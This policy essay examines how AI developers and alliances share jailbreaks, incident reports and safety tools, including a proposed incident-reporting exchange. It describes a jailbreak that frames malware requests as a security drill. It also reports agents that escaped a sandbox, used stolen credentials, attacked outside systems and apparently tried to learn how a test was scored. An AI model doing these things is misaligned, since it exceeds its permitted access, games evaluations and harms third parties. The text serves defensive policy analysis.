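Suppose a red-teamer at company A, a Forum member, finds a new jailbreak. A's model writes working malware if she presents the request as part of a security drill. She suspects the same trick would work on other companies' models. The Forum has published enough to trace part of what would happen next, and the rest is inference.

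| Step | What would happen | What the Forum documents | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | A decides that the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability | The category | Who at A decides |
| Clear | A's lawyers take out customer names, launch plans and trade secrets | Protection of intellectual property and antitrust compliance | The review itself |
| Send | A passes the prompts and a description to the other members | A secure, confidential exchange | The format, and whether all five others receive it |
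| Test | Company B tries the jailbreak on its own models | Permission to do so | That B does it, and how soon |
| Repair | B adds variants of the jailbreak to its classifier's training data | Permission to do so | That B does it, and that the repair works |
| Report back | B tells A what it found and how it repaired the flaw | Nothing specific | The whole step |
| Generalise | The Forum turns several such cases into guidance or a test set | Work of this kind on other material | That it would happen here |

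The Forum thus documents the rules for what members may share and how they may use it, but not the work that makes a model safer. Reporting back is especially important when members share mitigations. If B finds an easy repair and keeps it to itself, A has given away a discovery and learned nothing in return, much like the firm in Gordon and colleagues' model whose partner stops sharing.

Member companies also can't share a jailbreak they don't know about. Outside researchers find many jailbreaks but lack a safe and reliable way to report them to the companies, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. If a graduate student who feared losing her account had discovered the drill trick, the six companies might never have heard of it.

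Company B will also want to know how urgent A's report is. The Forum has proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The draft concerns jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it gives each one four scores from zero to three:

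| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing tools offer | The model is about as capable in an attack as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can run it with little effort |
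| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of computing, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain matters most because it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating. The drill trick might score three for deployment and still get a low rating if criminals could already buy equally good malware elsewhere. The capability gain score also depends on what other tools are available at the time, so a jailbreak that scores two this year could score zero once free tools can do the same.

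A shared scale would let B's team sort incoming reports without repeating all of A's analysis. It would be less useful to a smaller provider with a weaker model. Jailbreaks of that model would tend to score low because the model adds little to what attackers already have, but the provider would still have to deal with them. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. It has not said that members will use the scale in their confidential exchange.

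### The first year's results

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum said that this had supported its members' efforts to make their models safer, and in its May brief it claimed concrete improvements.

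A repository is more useful than a single warning because a company can run the whole collection against each new model before release and use the entries to train a classifier. A newcomer would struggle to assemble a collection as large as the one Anthropic used in its own tests. The Forum has not said how large the shared repositories are or how many members contribute to them.

The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could serve a good or bad purpose. A question about how a virus enters human cells may come from a medical student or from someone planning an attack, and the model usually can't distinguish the two. The Forum has prepared documents on emerging practice for answering such prompts, and sets of test questions on biological and cyber risks. This part of the work comes closest to sharing mitigations themselves. It could also stop users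 from taking a refused question to another company's chatbot, if members refuse similar requests.

In February the Frontier Model Forum said it aimed to share more about these resources later in the year. By the end of July, no brief or technical report on its publications page mentioned dual-use prompts in its title. The resources may be too sensitive to publish in full, but companies outside the Forum currently have no way to use them.

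The results are hard to assess because the Forum is reporting on its own members and has not published how many findings the companies exchanged, how quickly recipients responded, or how much safer any model became. A few totals would help outsiders judge the results without helping attackers. The share of exchanged jailbreaks that recipients already knew would show how much the members' lists overlap. Outsiders would also want to know how many of the new jailbreaks worked on the recipients' models and how long the repairs took.

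The six companies may have good reasons to keep individual cases secret, but those reasons do not apply to the total number of cases or the median repair time.

In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this expansion. Its standing page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, described only the member firms in June, and the Forum had announced no pilot by September, though it may have started one quietly. Even if it has, a small firm that adapts an open-weight model would have to wait longer than frontier developers outside the Forum, and its access would depend heavily on the criteria for joining.

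### Sharing against distillation

The Forum's best-known use is sharing information about attempts at adversarial distillation, which means training a model on another company's outputs in violation of its terms of service. The copier sends a very large number of questions to a stronger "teacher" model and trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were using the Forum this way in April 2026. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

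The companies want to detect the copying, find out who is behind it and stop it. Large volumes of requests are one sign of copying. If a copier spreads its questions over thousands of accounts and moves to another company when the first one blocks it, a description of the accounts' behaviour would help the second company recognise the same customer. Cybersecurity firms regularly exchange data of this kind.

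The companies have a commercial interest in this work. They fear that imitations will undercut them on price, and US officials have estimated the loss to Silicon Valley's AI developers at billions of dollars in profit a year, according to an anonymous source who described the findings to the paper. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so customers can run them without paying the original developer. Seen this way, the Forum is helping three competitors protect their income from cheaper rivals.

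Meserole makes a safety argument for the same work. He told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not the safeguards around it. State-linked attackers could use the copy against the United States, and if the copier releases it openly, criminals can use it without any filter.

A developer that trains a model on another model's answers doesn't acquire much of the original's safeguard system, including the classifiers that check those answers and the staff who watch for suspicious accounts. The new model could learn some refusals from the answers, but a developer interested in capability would probably leave them out of the training data. SemiAnalysis found that few models from large Chinese developers come with published safety results. This lends some support to the worry that copied models lack safeguards, although a developer can build safeguards without publishing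 tests of them.

This argument is incomplete, though. A company that trained an equally capable open-weight model from scratch would create the same danger of misuse, and the American developers would have no grounds to block it. Copying therefore increases the danger mainly by making such models arrive sooner or making more of them affordable. When the story appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation, so the size of this effect is unclear.

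Developers can have both commercial and safety reasons to cooperate against copying. The commercial motive may also explain why they cooperate so readily despite being competitors. A copier that succeeds against one of them can undercut them all, so they have less reason to free-ride than they do with an ordinary jailbreak. Their cooperation against copying is therefore only weak evidence that they share information about jailbreaks as freely. Even on distillation, they share less than they would like because they are unsure what antitrust guidance allows.

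This work could cause some trouble for smaller providers. Developers permit some distillation, for instance when an outside company uses it to build technology that doesn't compete with theirs. A start-up doing this may send the same sort of bulk requests as a company copying a model without permission. If three large developers shared a mistaken suspicion, the start-up could lose access to all three of their models at once. No such case is known, but it would be sensible to set up an appeal procedure before one occurs.

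### Developers testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have also exchanged safety findings outside the Forum. In the early summer of 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They gave each other access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. They relaxed some of the external safeguards, so the tests mostly measured the models' own behavior rather than how well the surrounding filters worked.

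Anthropic looked for flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and attempts to undermine oversight. It found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. All the models except o3 flattered users to some degree. OpenAI examined jailbreaks, factual errors, deception and how models handle conflicting instructions. The Claude models were good at prioritizing instructions from a higher authority, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They also declined to answer many factual questions, whereas OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

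The exercise was useful because a safety team tends to test for the failures it has already thought of, and a competitor's team will have thought of others. OpenAI could see how its models did in Anthropic's scenarios, and Anthropic could see how often its own models gave no answer. The results are not a ranking, since each company had built its tests around its own models and knew those models better. Neither company learned how the other had built its safeguards. Both published their findings, so a smaller provider could copy some of the test ideas without having taken part.

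OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a more formal arrangement, but reports differ on whether the talks are still in progress. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described a legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercial models through an API and keep none of the data. That article and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* both relied on a story in The Information and presented the negotiations as ongoing. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

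Ehsan's account is third-hand, from a podcast's summary of the reporting, but it fits the original story better. The Information's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, is in the past tense, and the story's summary places the idea in "the recent past", before the cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology. The two companies may have reopened the talks since. Until either confirms this, it is safer to treat the agreement as a proposal that failed at least once.

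The reported terms show how much each side wanted to protect. The testers would have had access only to models already on sale, so they would have found flaws only after customers could run into them. The ban on keeping data would have made it harder for a tester to train on the answers, but it could also have stopped the tester from checking months later whether the other company had fixed a fault. The tester would presumably also have had to delete transcripts of successful attacks, which are useful for building defences.

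Ehsan suggests several reasons why a company might back out. A rival's testers would learn where the company's model fails, and anyone who can send a model enough questions could distil it by training another model on the answers. A written warning from a competitor would also create a record that the company had been warned. Elon Musk, who proposed something similar, said that a developer's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after such a warning. These are plausible obstacles, but nobody has shown that any of them ended the talks.

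Ehsan also argues that only a legal requirement would make cross-testing stable, because a company that volunteers alone takes on the risk alone. He concedes that a requirement would raise the fixed cost of releasing a model, which large developers can absorb more easily than small ones. Two dominant companies might even certify each other in a way that kept competitors out and added little safety. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning their own standards body, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

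### Government institutes as carriers

A government institute that tests models from several developers can notice things that no single developer can. If its staff find that one jailbreak works on two companies' models, they can warn each company about its own model without revealing anything about the other's. They can also use what they learn from one company's defences to test the next company's more rigorously. They don't sell a competing product, which removes the main reason for a developer to distrust them.

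In the United States, many frontier developers have voluntary channels with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact for testing commercial models. Meserole describes these channels as bilateral, so a lesson reaches a second company only if CAISI passes it on. He wants existing channels strengthened before the government creates new ones. He also asks for clarity about when the public could obtain information that a company voluntarily gives an agency. A developer that fears a public-records request will be careful about what it writes down for CAISI.

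Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It publishes some of its results. Meserole cites an April 2026 evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network the institute had built for hacking tests. Another developer can learn from such a result what its own next model may be able to do, but it learns much less about how to stop a customer from using that ability.

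The institute's work also depends on access, which it briefly lost in 2026. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute the latest version of its Mythos model and did not explain why, according to earlier Bloomberg reporting cited by NDTV Profit. By 11 October, the Trump administration had dropped its objection, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

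Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is. While the block was in force, British testers could not look for flaws in a new American model before its release, or check whether another company's model shared them.

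Private evaluators could also carry lessons between developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Both worry that these evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion to prevent this include having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

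The bar would protect trade secrets, but it would also slow the spread of good ideas. An evaluator who had just seen an effective monitoring system at Anthropic would be well placed to notice that OpenAI lacked one. The companies could let her share general lessons but not product details, though one person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings says the two can overlap. To judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need information that the developer considers valuable intellectual property, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

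Developers share lessons more easily when they concern methods of measurement. NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, runs an AI consortium that began with more than 280 organisations and is inviting new members. It is restarting a group on chemical and biological security, in which members will share ways to measure and evaluate AI in that field. Other groups are working on test methods and on templates for documenting models. A technically capable small company can apply to join and could learn how to test its model for dangerous knowledge. However, NIST does not promise members access to other companies' jailbreaks or the fixes for them.

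## Open alliances and shared incident reports

The Frontier Model Forum and the government institutes deal mainly with companies that train frontier models. On 27 July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a larger and more varied group, to develop and share security tools for AI. Eight days later, the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report what went wrong when an AI agent broke into a system or leaked data.

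### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, during an internal test of their hacking ability. They had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). After investigating, METR reported in late August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to get the answers.

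Any developer that runs such tests can learn from this to check whether agents can reach each other, because cutting them off from the internet is not enough.

The alliance's founders drew a different lesson from the incident, based on Hugging Face's experience. NVIDIA's launch statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, recounts that closed AI tools blocked Hugging Face's forensic work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion. A small company could copy this at little cost by keeping an open-weight model ready and testing in advance whether it will help with an investigation. A safeguard that blocks analysis of an attack may leave the victim without help, so developers of closed models would need some way to recognise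 defenders and let them through.

Nvidia goes further and asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets. It has a commercial interest in this, because it sells the chips that companies need to run open models themselves. Mark Weatherford, its head of cybersecurity policy, said at a conference in Prague that Nvidia was trying to get ahead of the debate about new AI laws, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). The alliance is partly a campaign for open models, with the Hugging Face story as its best argument.

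SiliconANGLE counted roughly two dozen founders at the alliance's launch, while StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* counted more than 35. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* put membership at more than 120 organisations by 4 August. Members include several developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as Mistral, Cohere, Reflection AI and the research group EleutherAI. Most of the others use AI or sell security products, so the alliance probably knows more about how agents fail when customers use them than about how to train a safer model. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both bodies, but the Forum's confidentiality rules presumably stop them from sharing its findings with the alliance.

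### What members would report, and when

Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting of the SAFE proposal. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, presents it as a starting point for public comment in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report three kinds of event. In the first, an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without permission. In the second, it breaches confidential information. In the third, an agent keeps probing a live target after its operator has begun to suspect that the agent doesn't have permission. Members would also report certain near misses.

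Under the draft, a company must report an event even if its model or staff believed the target was a simulation, though it may offer that belief as an explanation. This matters for tests of hacking ability, where a developer may tell a model that all its targets are simulated and then mistakenly connect it to the real internet.

The proposed schedule has five steps:

| Deadline | What the member does |
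|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

Press accounts of the deadlines do not conflict, but they seem to differ because most list only some of them. Axios omits the 72-hour notice, while Cybersecurity Dive includes it but omits the 90-day update. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a commentary, lists all five deadlines.

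The 30-day deadline is the weakest of the five because members have to meet it only "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. A company facing a lawsuit, for example, will nearly always have a legal reason to wait.

The effect of the deadline also depends on whether the four business days start at the incident or at its discovery. At the end of July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked outside targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Some of those evaluations dated back to April. Anthropic would have missed a deadline counted from the incident by months, but it could have met one counted from discovery without checking its logs any sooner. Counting from discovery is fairer, since companies can't report incidents they don't know about, but it rewards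 them for not looking. SAFE would therefore need a separate rule requiring companies to check for incidents.

Members would have to preserve evidence as well. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did), tool calls, logs, configurations, model and safeguard versions, credentials, human approvals and a full timeline. A large developer probably records most of this already. A start-up that rents its model from another company may not know which version of the safeguards was running at the time of an incident, and would have to ask its supplier.

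SAFE combines features of information sharing and incident reporting, which the Frontier Model Forum wants to keep separate. Joining is voluntary, but companies that join accept deadlines like those of incident reporting. The Forum values expertise from cybersecurity, where the exchange of threat intelligence is more mature, but it also asks for clearer legal protections for companies that share information, which the SAFE draft does not offer.

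### From an incident to a detection rule

After receiving a report, SAFE would review the whole system around the agent. According to the Linux Foundation, this includes the model, its safeguards, tools, runtime environment (the software in which the agent runs), monitoring, human operators and suppliers. THE Journal reports that one question would be whether a partner, such as a cloud company or an evaluation contractor, had undone a control the developer was relying on. Analysts would then look for the same failure in other reports and recommend a control against it.

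The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents show how this could work. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, whereas an error at Anthropic left the evaluations open to the internet. In both cases the developer believed that its test environment was closed, and it was not. For unintended access to real systems, the draft suggests five controls:

| Suggested control | How it works | Would it have helped? |
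|---|---|---|
| Default-deny network egress | The system blocks every outgoing connection that nobody has approved | Probably at Anthropic; less certain at OpenAI, whose models escaped |
| Target allowlists | The agent may act only against named systems | Yes, if enforced outside the agent's reach |
| Independent isolation checks | Someone other than the test team confirms that the environment is closed | Probably at Anthropic; a check before the test might have found OpenAI's sandbox intact |
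| Real-time action monitoring | People or software watch what the agent does as it does it | Possibly in both cases |
| Automatic stops | The agent halts when its permitted scope is uncertain | Only if the system noticed the uncertainty |

The first two columns follow the draft as THE Journal describes it. The third is a judgement based on the public accounts, and a full investigation might change it.

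SAFE could publish such a recommendation as a reusable test, a machine-readable policy, a detection rule or a sample configuration. A test might try to reach an outside address before each evaluation and cancel the evaluation if the connection succeeds. The matching detection rule would raise an alarm when an agent contacts an address not on its list. A company with three safety staff could install either one much faster than it could study the incident reports, but someone would have to keep the test and the rule up to date.

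In ordinary software security, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker, the maker issues a patch, and the flaw receives a public identifier. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that agents don't fit this routine (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). When a model finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be nothing to patch, and the model may behave differently next time. This is a fair objection to copying the software routine, but the same problem also limits SAFE's detection rules. They can reliably detect that an agent has crossed a network boundary, but will have more trouble recognising the behaviour that led there.

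Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Companies may also find near misses the easiest incidents to keep quiet about, because no victim will complain.

Missing reports would weaken this kind of analysis disproportionately, because it takes at least two reports to suspect a pattern. Suppose that each of 120 members has a 2 per cent chance a year of suffering a certain kind of failure. One company alone would see it about once in 50 years. If members reported every failure, SAFE would have a 69 per cent chance of receiving at least two reports in a year. If they reported only half, the chance would fall to 34 per cent, and if they reported a quarter, to 12 per cent.

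### The proposal since August

The Linux Foundation gave no closing date for comments when it published the draft. On 2 September it announced that it had taken over governance of the alliance from Nvidia, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as the current request for comments. No final text or working exchange seems to have followed by mid-October, so the deadlines and controls above are still proposals that no company has had to meet.

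Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not joined the alliance by 9 October, according to Tech.eu. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Weatherford said the Linux Foundation had a queue of "hundreds and hundreds of companies" to vet, but he did not say whether OpenAI was in it. The alliance has continued to grow, and the software company GitLab announced its membership on 19 October in *Building AI security in the open* (2026).

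The absent companies do support other open-source efforts. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security from donors including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI and Google also signed the open letter that led to the alliance, according to Tech.eu, citing TechCrunch. The absent companies may dislike the alliance's campaign against relying on "a few opaque systems", which criticizes their own products. They also have a joint project, the standards body they hope to open by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a Hindi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026).

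Their absence would leave large gaps in SAFE's evidence. Hugging Face is a member and could report what happened on its servers, but OpenAI held the agents' traces. An analyst with only Hugging Face's logs could see how the agents had tried to get in but would have to guess why.

### Older open channels

Several other bodies collect or publish knowledge about AI security, and most are open to companies that the Frontier Model Forum would not admit. They differ mainly in whether they work from reports of real incidents or from experts' general experience.

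| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI (2024) | Engineers' experience, in working groups | Free guidance, such as principles for AI agents | Large developers, cloud and security companies; outsiders can contribute |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing (2024) | Reports of attacks and failures in AI systems in use | Anonymised incident data for a circle of contributors | Anyone may report; MITRE selects who joins the circle |
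| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications (2023) | Proposals and reviews from volunteers | A free list of common risks, with examples and countermeasures | Anyone |
| AI-ISAC (proposed in 2025) | Information on threats to AI security | Warnings and intelligence | US critical-infrastructure sectors |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Anthropic have backed the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) from the beginning, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. An Anthropic employee and an IBM employee chair its technical steering committee, according to CoSAI. Its working groups cover subjects including the software supply chain of AI systems and how defenders should prepare.

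The coalition's guidance also shows that a published principle can achieve little by itself. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* describes the coalition's principles for agents, which should have strict permissions tied to their purpose, fail in predictable ways, and run under real-time monitoring. The coalition published these principles about a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had helped found the coalition, so it almost certainly had access to them. An incident report would add the circumstances in which a sensible rule failed, which general guidance usually leaves out.

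MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, comes closer to SAFE. It accepts incident reports, removes identifying details and shares the data with contributors. Its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, gives defenders a common vocabulary, as its older ATT&CK catalogue does for ordinary hacking. A small company can read ATLAS without reporting anything, but it must be accepted as a contributor to see the incident data.

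Guidance from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common weaknesses in web applications, takes the least effort to use. Its list for language-model applications starts with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model processes. Each entry includes countermeasures, so a developer can use the list as a checklist in an afternoon. The list covers common risks, so it won't include an attack that appeared last week.

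In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about AI threats, modelled on older ISACs. A year later, the Linux Foundation wrote that there was still no broadly adopted framework for confidentially sharing AI failures. Even if the AI-ISAC had begun work by August 2026, it had evidently not filled that gap.

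A smaller company now has to decide which of these bodies to follow, and their advice overlaps. In April 2026, eight initiatives that publish AI security guidance, including the Coalition for Secure AI, agreed to coordinate under the name MOSAIC. They described current standards as fragmented and chose light coordination rather than forming another committee.

### Aviation's confidential reports

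The Linux Foundation presents SAFE as an heir to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which dates from 1976. ASRS grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. By NASA's account, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident at the same place about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

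The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect such reports itself. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* describes how NASA now removes identifying details and sends back proof of filing, and how the FAA waives penalties for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. Pilots and others have filed more than a million reports, and NASA has never exposed a reporter's identity.

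In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, gives an example from his own flying. Air traffic control told him to remain clear of a block of controlled airspace, but another radio call cut into the instruction and he thought he had permission to enter. Nothing happened, but he reported it because another pilot could make the same mistake in more dangerous conditions.

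*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems on seven features, drawing on nine cases from safety-critical industries. These features show how far SAFE departs from its model.

| Feature | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn from errors before they cause accidents | Learn from incidents and recommend controls |
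| Who reports to whom | Individuals, such as pilots and controllers, to NASA | Organisations, to an exchange of organisations |
| Type of event | Almost any unsafe situation in aviation | Mainly unauthorised access and breaches of confidential information |
| Harm required | None; most reports concern errors and near misses | None for certain near misses |
| Compulsion | None | None to join; deadlines for members |
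| Anonymity | NASA removes names | Confidential first report, then notices to those affected and usually a public report |
| What follows | Alerts, a public database and a safety bulletin | Analysis, recommendations, tests and detection rules |

The second and sixth rows matter most. A pilot who reports gets a waiver and is not publicly named, while a company that reports to SAFE gets no waiver and may have to tell the public within a month what it did. Any pilot can read the lessons without contributing, so aviation overcame free-riding by rewarding reporting itself. SAFE has no comparable reward, so a company could stay out and still use whatever the exchange publishes.

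SAFE could give companies a reason to join by restricting its lessons to members, but the smallest companies would lose the most. Accascina argues for keeping reports confidential and making lessons public, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. He points out that developers outside the exchange would otherwise repeat mistakes that members already understand, and those mistakes could eventually harm the members too. He also wants public-interest institutions to help design the exchange. Under the draft, governments and standards bodies may take part only as observers without control.

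Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the harness, the software that runs an agent and has access to everything it does, is like a flight recorder. But flight recorders are used mainly in accident investigations, which a separate federal board conducts with legal powers to obtain evidence, whereas NASA's system relies on voluntary reports. SAFE would seek the kind of data a flight recorder provides, but without the board's legal powers.

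The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme may be a closer precedent. Airlines contribute flight data and staff reports, which MITRE pools and analyses under rules that protect each airline's identity. The contributors are competing companies, as they would be in SAFE, and MITRE does not sell them products.

AI also lacks aviation's independent observers. Justin Philip Flores, replying to Accascina, observed that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without waiting for the pilot to report it. With AI agents, the public usually doesn't learn of an incident until a provider chooses to disclose it. Accascina conceded the point but answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record. However, voluntary reports, even if perfectly recorded, cannot show how often a failure occurs, as NASA cautions about its own database.

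This is the main argument for combining voluntary reports with compulsory ones. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends that governments require companies to report defined incidents to an independent outside body. Voluntary channels can then collect the near misses that fall outside any legal definition. SAFE could collect these voluntary reports, but it can't force developers to submit them.

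### Cybersecurity's sharing centres

The ISACs and related exchanges are closer to SAFE in one respect, because their members are organisations with lawyers and competitors. Those members have a poor record of contributing, as the 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cited already suggested.

Companies can be protected from lawsuits and still prefer to receive threat data rather than share it. In 2015 Congress protected companies from lawsuits over certain exchanges of cyber-threat data, and the Department of Homeland Security ran a free automated service for these exchanges. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing to the service, though many more were receiving data. The department's inspector general later found that the number of threat indicators the service shared had fallen by more than 90 per cent between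 2020 and 2022, in part because one federal agency had stopped contributing. These figures describe a single government service, and some private ISACs may do better, but they show that an exchange with hundreds of participants can depend on one of them.

Small members have gained most visibly where an information-sharing centre did security work for them. The Multi-State ISAC served thousands of American state and local bodies, including towns and school districts, many with hardly any security staff. Federal money let it offer monitoring and warnings free of charge, and members could benefit without discovering threats themselves. When the federal funding ended in September 2025, the centre began charging for membership, which is hardest on the towns that needed it most. Membership counts don't measure how many attacks the centre prevented, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

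An AI exchange would share information that is harder to use than what companies exchange about cyberattacks. Much of the cyberattack information consists of technical indicators, such as the internet address of an attacking server, which a recipient can add to a blocklist within minutes, whatever software it runs. If the exchange instead describes how one company's agent reasoned its way into attacking a stranger, another developer has to test whether its own model would do the same, and a small developer may need the exchange's staff to build the test.

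## Safety tools and models released for others to use

A company that can't rebuild a safeguard from a published paper may be able to download one. Several developers have released free safety classifiers and test software, and some industry bodies run databases that companies can check their users' activity against. Downloading a safeguard saves most of the work of copying a system such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but the company still has to choose the settings, run the software and decide how to respond when it flags something.

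### How a request passes through a classifier

Suppose a start-up offers a chatbot for teenagers and wants to keep it from encouraging violence. It installs Shieldstral, a classifier that the French developer Mistral released in August 2026 as a member of the Open Secure AI Alliance. For each message, the start-up's software fills in a template with an instruction on how strict to be, a yes-or-no question about the content, and the message itself. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe what happens next. The classifier calculates one number for "yes" and one for "no", and a formula turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

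s = exp(z(yes)) / (exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no)))

If the two numbers are 2 and 0, the score is 0.88. Mistral's team uses a threshold of 0.5, so the software would flag this message. A start-up that wanted to flag fewer messages could set the threshold at 0.9, and the software would not flag this one.

The start-up can run the same check on the chatbot's answers before the user sees them. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's documentation for a rival classifier, compares checking requests with checking answers. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking requests prevented more violations but also led to more refusals. If the check is on the answer instead, the chatbot may handle a bad request well, in which case there is nothing to block.

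Llama Guard 4 returns the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the content is unsafe, a code for the type of harm, such as S9 for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, which takes more time and computing power but lets staff see why it flagged something. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company uses a similar internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and in some launches safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of all computing. Safety Reasoner is the second stage of the two-stage filter that OpenAI uses on subjects such as biology.

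### Fixed categories and written policies

Developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of examples labelled according to a policy, without giving it the policy itself. Llama Guard 4 works this way and covers 14 fixed categories, from violent crime to false information about elections. A company can install it without writing any rules, but some of the categories may not suit its product. One covers specialised medical, legal and financial advice, so a start-up selling legal advice would have to ignore those flags.

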